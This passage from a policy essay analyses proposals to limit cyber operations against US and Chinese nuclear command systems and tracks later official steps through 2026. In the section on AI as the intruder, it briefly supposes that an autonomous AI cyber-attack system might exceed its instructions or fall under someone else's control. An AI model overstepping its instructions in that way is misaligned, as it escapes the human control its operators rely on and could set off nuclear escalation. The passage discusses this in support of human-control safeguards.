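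The third promise would protect some or all of the satellites that warn of attack or support nuclear forces in other ways. It could ban only hacking, or every kind of attack. Or it could ban spoofing, which feeds a system false signals, but allow jamming, which blocks real ones. Levite and colleagues think this might be more practical than a promise about all of NC3, because the two countries would not have to say exactly what NC3 includes or explain what each satellite is for.

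That advantage holds best if the promise covers whole classes of satellites. If it covers only "strategic" ones, someone still has to decide which satellites qualify, and many also serve conventional forces that each side would want to disrupt in a war. The exception for jamming is also questionable, since a government that suddenly loses contact with its warning satellites may panic too. Jiang (2026), who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, notes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that hackers could compromise nuclear command systems through ground stations as well as satellites. A promise about objects in orbit would therefore have to cover the stations that control them.

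Under the fourth promise, each government would control destabilizing cyber activity by groups under its direction, anyone operating from its territory, anyone using tools it had developed, and allies over whom it had considerable influence. Experts on both sides agreed that third parties made the problem much worse, but the two sides switched roles on this promise. American experts stressed that both countries had an interest in it and said that Chinese steps would help build trust. Chinese experts doubted that it was feasible in the political climate of the time.

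Levite and colleagues do not explain the Chinese doubts any further. China may have worried about becoming responsible for every hacker on its territory when the United States was already indicting Chinese officers. The promise would also be awkward for the United States, which has many allies and whose expertise spreads to other countries. Former National Security Agency employees helped the United Arab Emirates build spying tools that the country used against Americans and its own citizens. The United States would have to decide whether it was responsible for such cases.

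Chinese experts favored the promise that would mainly restrain American military hackers, and American experts favored the one they expected to restrain hackers in China. The two promises might be easier to negotiate together than either would be alone, though Levite and colleagues do not propose such a trade.

### Steps that need no agreement

Each government could also supervise its own hackers better, without telling the other. Levite and colleagues recommend reviewing cyber operations at five levels:

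1. **Policy:** How would people at home and abroad react if they discovered the operation?
2. **Technical:** Will the tool do what its makers intend and nothing more? What if someone captures it and turns it on other targets, including in the country that built it?
3. **Operational:** Does an authorized chain of command have control of the operation?
4. **Intelligence:** What sources and methods would the country lose if the operation came to light?
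5. **Legal:** Do both the tool and the operation comply with the law of armed conflict and other relevant law?

If officials in the Taiwan example had asked the first question, they might have stopped or limited the intrusion. But such a review depends on what the reviewers know about the target, and the operators did not know that the network had a nuclear role.

American experts therefore suggested that cyber operators, nuclear operators and policymakers work together on classified assessments of the risks of hacking Chinese NC3, including the risk that malware might spread or that China might misread an operation. They would also hold tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented crisis. Levite and colleagues think Chinese officials would benefit from doing the same. In their conclusion, they put this internal work first, followed by briefings for top leaders and then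 a cautious dialogue between the two countries. Mutual restraint would come only if the dialogue went well and relations improved.

In the meantime, the two governments could consider telling each other that they would view any attempt to interfere with their NC3 as a grave threat to their security. Each would also acknowledge that the other held the same view. Their most senior officials could do this in private.

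A statement like this discloses no list of systems and requires no verification. The first half would add little on the American side, because the Pentagon had already said publicly in its 2018 nuclear policy that the United States might consider nuclear retaliation for nonnuclear attacks on its command and warning systems. The acknowledgment would be new, because it would put on record that Washington understands how China would see an American operation. But the statement leaves open whether spying counts as interference, the question most likely to arise in a crisis.

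### What the coauthors said in public

In their op-ed for Defense One, Perkovich and Levite recommended safeguards rather than a ban. The most important was for political leaders to closely supervise any operation that penetrates highly sensitive systems, whether for spying or to prepare an attack. They wrote that leaders should assume the other side will eventually discover the operation, and ask how they would react in its place. The next safeguard was to have independent "red teams" look for dangers in a proposed operation, because Perkovich and Levite thought it too risky to let the people who propose or run an operation review it themselves. They added that either country could adopt these safeguards without waiting for the other.

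Lu Chuanying told the South China Morning Post that the best solution would be a legal agreement banning countries from launching cyber attacks on each other's nuclear systems. But Lu thought distrust would make such an agreement very hard to reach, and that it would be hard to verify because tracing an intruder is "very hard or nearly impossible." Lu also said that nuclear states had little motivation to reduce the risk together because they did not fully understand it. After an airplane crash, a country may publish the technical cause so that others can take precautions, but countries do not share information about their nuclear failures in this way.

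In the same article, Lyu Jinghua, the retired Chinese colonel on Carnegie's team, suggested using existing channels instead of making a new agreement. The two countries could, for example, discuss the subject in their Diplomatic and Security Dialogue and over the defense ministry's hotline.

The coauthors' public comments differ less than the dispute between their experts might suggest. Lu wanted a ban more than Perkovich and Levite seemed to, but did not expect one soon. They disagreed mainly about the ideal outcome, and much less about what the governments could do right away.

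### Making NC3 harder to disable

A government could also work to keep its nuclear command system running after someone hacks it. In *Protecting Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Below the Threshold of Armed Conflict*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organization, Matteucci (2021) argues that the United States should assume intruders will get in. Threats of retaliation do little to stop them, because quiet intrusions are hard to detect and trace, and a nuclear response to one would not be believable.

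Matteucci recommends security standards for every stage of a system's life, and a chief engineer to oversee how the parts of the next American NC3 system work together. If money is short, the government should concentrate on a "thin line" of the most vital systems. It should also plan for crises in which it cannot identify the attacker, and use red teams to look for weaknesses. Matteucci cites a simple test from 2011 in which officials dropped computer discs and flash drives in the Pentagon's parking lot. Employees put 90 percent of the discs with an official logo on the case into Pentagon computers.

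Unlike a promise of restraint, resilience does not depend on China's honesty, and it helps against third parties that a deal between Beijing and Washington would not bind. It could also make escalation less likely, because a government that trusts its backup links has less reason to panic when one of them fails.

But resilience does not help the victim work out why an intruder is there, and it does not keep intruders away from information about where mobile missiles are. It may also alarm the other side. Chinese experts believe that planned improvements to American NC3 go well beyond defense against hackers and would make a first strike on China easier. One Chinese participant in the project favored measures that only protect a country's own systems, such as isolation, backups and safer supply chains. Participants saw similar Chinese steps, including backup power and limited internet access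 for NC3, as potentially stabilizing.

Matteucci argued against relying on deterrence, not against restraint, and cites Levite and colleagues in support of talks that might give adversaries less reason to attack NC3. The two approaches also overlap in practice. To defend a thin line, American officials would first have to decide in secret which systems belong to it, and they would have to make much the same decision before giving China a list. A country with reliable backups could also more safely exchange promises that it cannot verify, because it would lose less if the other side cheated.

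## How the report was received and what governments did afterwards

The paper's publishers did much to publicize it. Carnegie's newsletter, *Proliferation News*, led with it on April 8, 2021, the day it came out, and reprinted a paragraph of the summary without comment. The Shanghai institute put the Chinese edition on its website the same month. Perkovich and Levite wrote an op-ed for Defense One warning leaders in both countries that the longer they put off talking, "the greater the responsibility they will bear for the war that could come."

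The main press report appeared in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. The article quotes two of the coauthors and no outside expert. It adds a comparison that is not in the paper. According to a 2020 Pentagon report, the United States had about 5,800 nuclear warheads and China had about 200.

According to the article, the paper found that a country that discovered spies in its NC3 might use its nuclear weapons before it lost them. The article and the wargame study by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer both follow Chen Dongxiao's foreword on this point rather than the body of the paper, which is more cautious. Readers who know the paper only from these accounts will think it makes a stronger claim about nuclear use than it does.

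Matteucci cited the paper to argue for talks with adversaries. Neither that work nor the wargame study reviews the paper, and no independent review seems to have examined its argument in detail. Its authors hoped officials would use it in talks. There is no public evidence that officials did, though they would probably have kept such discussions private.

In May 2021 Lu Chuanying made much the same argument about the danger of hacking between the United States and Russia in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper. Several passages, including the sentence about pressure to use nuclear weapons, follow the two forewords to the Carnegie paper almost word for word, with Russia in China's place. Lu mentions neither the paper nor China's nuclear command system. Levite and colleagues had observed that Chinese scholars mostly approached the subject through past cases such as Stuxnet, the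 malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Lu's article also discusses the danger through other countries.

### Later proposals that resemble the four promises

Two later sets of expert proposals overlap with the promises in the 2021 paper. American and Russian experts developed the first, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative published in September 2023. The second appeared in September 2026 in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, in which Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University gave an American and a Chinese view. Baptista and Chen (2026) described its contents for Reuters in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

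| Promise in the 2021 paper | American and Russian experts, 2023 | Sisson and Jiang, 2026, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of core NC3, even to spy | Yes, and out of nuclear weapons, delivery systems and their suppliers | Only forbids AI to attack NC3 on its own |
| Let only top leaders authorize an attack on NC3 | Yes, for any operation that could disrupt nuclear deterrence | A human must start any AI-enabled attack |
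| Leave the most important satellites alone | Only as part of warning systems | Not mentioned |
| Control third parties | Yes, for groups operating from either country's territory | Not mentioned |

The similarity to the 2023 proposals does not show that the Carnegie paper influenced them. The American and Russian experts first met in Moscow in 2019 and finished their discussions in 2021. They started from the findings of a study group that the Nuclear Threat Initiative set up in 2016. Levite and colleagues also cite that group's 2018 report, so both projects drew on some of the same earlier work.

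The 2023 promise to stay out of nuclear systems is also broader, because it would protect the nuclear forces of any country that complies with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), not just those of the two countries making it. China belongs to the treaty, so if Washington made this promise to Moscow and considered China compliant, it would also be promising not to hack Chinese NC3.

The two groups disagree about how much a state would lose by forgoing intelligence from inside another country's NC3. Levite and colleagues see the value of that intelligence as the main temptation to break in. According to the 2023 recommendations, it would probably not be decisive, so neither country would lose much without it. That may be more plausible for the United States and Russia, which spent decades counting and inspecting each other's weapons under treaties, than for the United States and China.

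Several of the 2023 ideas are not among the four promises. The experts want both governments to stop threatening nuclear retaliation for cyber attacks, with a possible exception for attacks that severely damage NC3. They also want them to give notice of military exercises that involve hacking, modeled on a 1972 American-Soviet agreement about incidents at sea. Lu's article mentions a similar Russian suggestion, and officials in Washington and Moscow had raised the idea before 2021.

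Another proposal is to pool information about planned missile and space launches, so that officers can check an alarm against a list. This could help if hackers made a radar show missiles that did not exist. The experts suggest that China could join. The precedent is discouraging, though. In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to open a joint center in Moscow for sharing warning data, but disputes over taxes, legal liability and missile defense stalled it, and it had not opened after more than a decade of effort.

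### AI as the intruder

The 2021 paper discussed artificial intelligence mainly as a weakness inside a country's own warning and command systems, while Sisson and Jiang are concerned with AI that attacks another country's systems. Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyber attack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure, because an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might not be able to tell whether the attack was ordered or accidental.

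Jiang wants explicit rules that AI may never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, along with protection for energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, since each could otherwise use the phrase to justify a different amount of machine autonomy. A military hotline for AI incidents would address a new kind of misunderstanding, in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone has worked out what happened. A government could use the hotline to say that an operation was accidental or unauthorized, or that it was still investigating.

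As Baptista and Chen describe them, these rules would not address most of the 2021 problem, because they allow a human to order an attack on NC3 and do not cover spying. The American operators in the Taiwan example would not break any of them. Sisson's rule resembles the 2021 promise about authorization, but it is weaker if "a human" can be a junior officer instead of the president.

In a separate policy brief, Jiang comes closer to the promise to stay out of NC3 by recommending that Washington and Beijing explore a commitment not to attack the AI systems in each other's NC3. The commitment would presumably apply to human hackers as well, but it would protect only part of NC3, and an attacker might be unable to tell which parts of a secret network use AI.

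Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, sees a practical reason to approach the subject through AI: worry about AI has created a willingness to cooperate that traditional arms control now lacks. New START has expired, and the NPT's review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document. The center also argues that agreements can last despite rapid technological change, because militaries take years to absorb a new technology and an agreement reached now would still apply to systems they adopt years later. Rapid change is less of a problem for the 2021 promises, because they mostly restrict targets rather than techniques.

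By mid-September 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government had publicly endorsed the Sisson and Jiang proposals. Both governments are wary of rules that might slow their own AI development. President Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, while Beijing sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance.

### What the two governments did

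President Biden and President Xi discussed nuclear weapons at a virtual summit in November 2021. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said they had agreed to "look to begin to carry forward discussion on strategic stability," according to Zhao (2024), a Carnegie scholar whom the Chinese team had consulted for the 2021 paper. The wording committed them to very little. A year later, Santoro (2022) wrote in *二轨和1.5轨中美战略核对话*, a study of unofficial nuclear talks, that the two governments had never held a dedicated dialogue on strategic nuclear issues.

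Santoro, who runs the Pacific Forum, a think tank that organized many of the unofficial talks, says they progressed slowly. The experts spent years agreeing on vocabulary. Chinese participants avoided the word "deterrence," for example, because to them it implied blackmail. From 2018 the seniority and quality of the Chinese participants fell sharply, and most of the funding eventually ran out. The Carnegie and Shanghai teams were working during the same years. Santoro thinks such talks help each side understand the other but cannot tell whether they changed any official's mind.

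The Chinese and American governments held arms control talks in Washington in November 2023. China suspended further rounds in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. It had also cancelled several channels for military contact earlier, in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore those channels.

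Biden and Xi reached their best-known nuclear understanding in November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says that five years of unofficial dialogue run by Brookings laid the groundwork. The organizers are describing their own success, but they do link specific talks to a specific result, and nobody seems to have done that for the Carnegie paper.

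The 2024 statement does not cover hacking. If an intruder fed false warnings to a president who then ordered a launch, a human would still have made the decision. The statement is also not a formal commitment, and Perry World House writes that governments have yet to make one on this point. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) urged the Trump administration to reaffirm the principle and let working-level experts settle what it requires in practice.

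In November 2025 China published its first arms control white paper with a chapter on security in space, cyberspace and AI. Jiang reads it as a sign that China wants a larger part in writing the rules, and writes that Beijing is increasingly worried about how new technologies link risks in space, cyberspace, AI and nuclear weapons. In summarizing the paper, Jiang mentions no Chinese pledge to stay out of other countries' NC3. Sparing AI systems within NC3 is one of Jiang's own recommendations, which suggests that it was not yet Chinese policy.

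When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that China's Foreign Ministry said the two countries would also sign a memorandum on preventing crises and improving crisis communications between their militaries. The one-page Chinese statement gave few details.

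The two governments described the AI agreement differently. The Chinese account says that AI "must be kept under human control." The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) describes the talks as a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the channel as one for "SI incidents." The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to use the new term.

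In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the agreement as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control, meaning a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and might keep an accident from escalating. It limits neither country's AI, does not change the balance of power between them, and has no means of verification or enforcement. The dialogue and crisis messages that Levite and colleagues recommended belong in the same category. The promise they proposed to stay out of core NC3 would be more demanding because it would restrict what each country's hackers do, but it would be just as hard to verify.

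None of these official steps, as the governments have described them, covers cyber operations against NC3. The AI channel might help if an autonomous system broke into a nuclear network. But technicians who find malware may not know whether a person or an AI put it there, so they might not be sure the incident belongs in that channel.

One official measure addresses the hacking of nuclear systems. Congress required the Pentagon to review whether American nuclear weapons, command systems and warning systems are "fail-safe," and the Biden administration announced the review in 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative had campaigned for it. The review can make American NC3 safer, but it does not restrain American operations against Chinese NC3.

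### Whether the old channels still work

Levite and colleagues hoped that the two countries could begin with channels they already had, but some of these were inactive. Their summary lists a dialogue between the two militaries' joint staffs among the "existing forums," though they say in the body of the paper that it began in 2017 and stopped in 2018. The Diplomatic and Security Dialogue, which they suggested for senior officials, had not met since November 2018.

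Levite, Lyu, Perkovich and their coauthors also proposed extending a 2014 memorandum on safe behavior at sea and in the air to cover cyber operations, and having the two countries' computer emergency teams share more information. Neither government has announced either change. The emergency teams work largely out of public view, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much they still share.

The defense hotline matters most in a crisis, and Levite and colleagues thought it well suited to cyber incidents involving NC3. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to answer calls from their American counterparts. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom Baptista and Chen quote, explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which "may take days if not longer."

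This is a serious problem for the version of the promise that relies on one country notifying the other when it finds an intruder. In the Taiwan example, an American answer to a Chinese complaint would be useful only if it came before the missiles left their bases. If the Americans complained, they might wait days while Chinese leaders conferred, and could easily take the silence for an admission. A new hotline for AI incidents would have the same weakness unless Beijing let someone answer it sooner.

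### Whether either side has shown restraint

The two governments have continued to accuse each other of hacking. In February 2024, American security agencies said a Chinese state-sponsored group they call Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organizations. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a major crisis or war. China denies this. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the U.S. National Security Agency of hacking the center that keeps China's standard time, and said damage there could disrupt communications, finance and power supplies.

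Neither accusation concerns a proven operation against NC3. But Levite and colleagues count power supplies and other supporting systems as part of NC3, and American agencies say Volt Typhoon hackers entered such sectors to prepare for a conflict. If they are right, China has not avoided the kind of system where an intruder might unintentionally affect nuclear forces. The Chinese accusation, if true, raises a similar concern about the United States, though the role of a national time service in China's nuclear forces is less clear.

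Public evidence cannot show whether either country has stayed out of the other's core NC3. A government that found an intruder there would have good reason to keep quiet, as the Chinese leaders do in the Taiwan example, so public silence is weak evidence of restraint.
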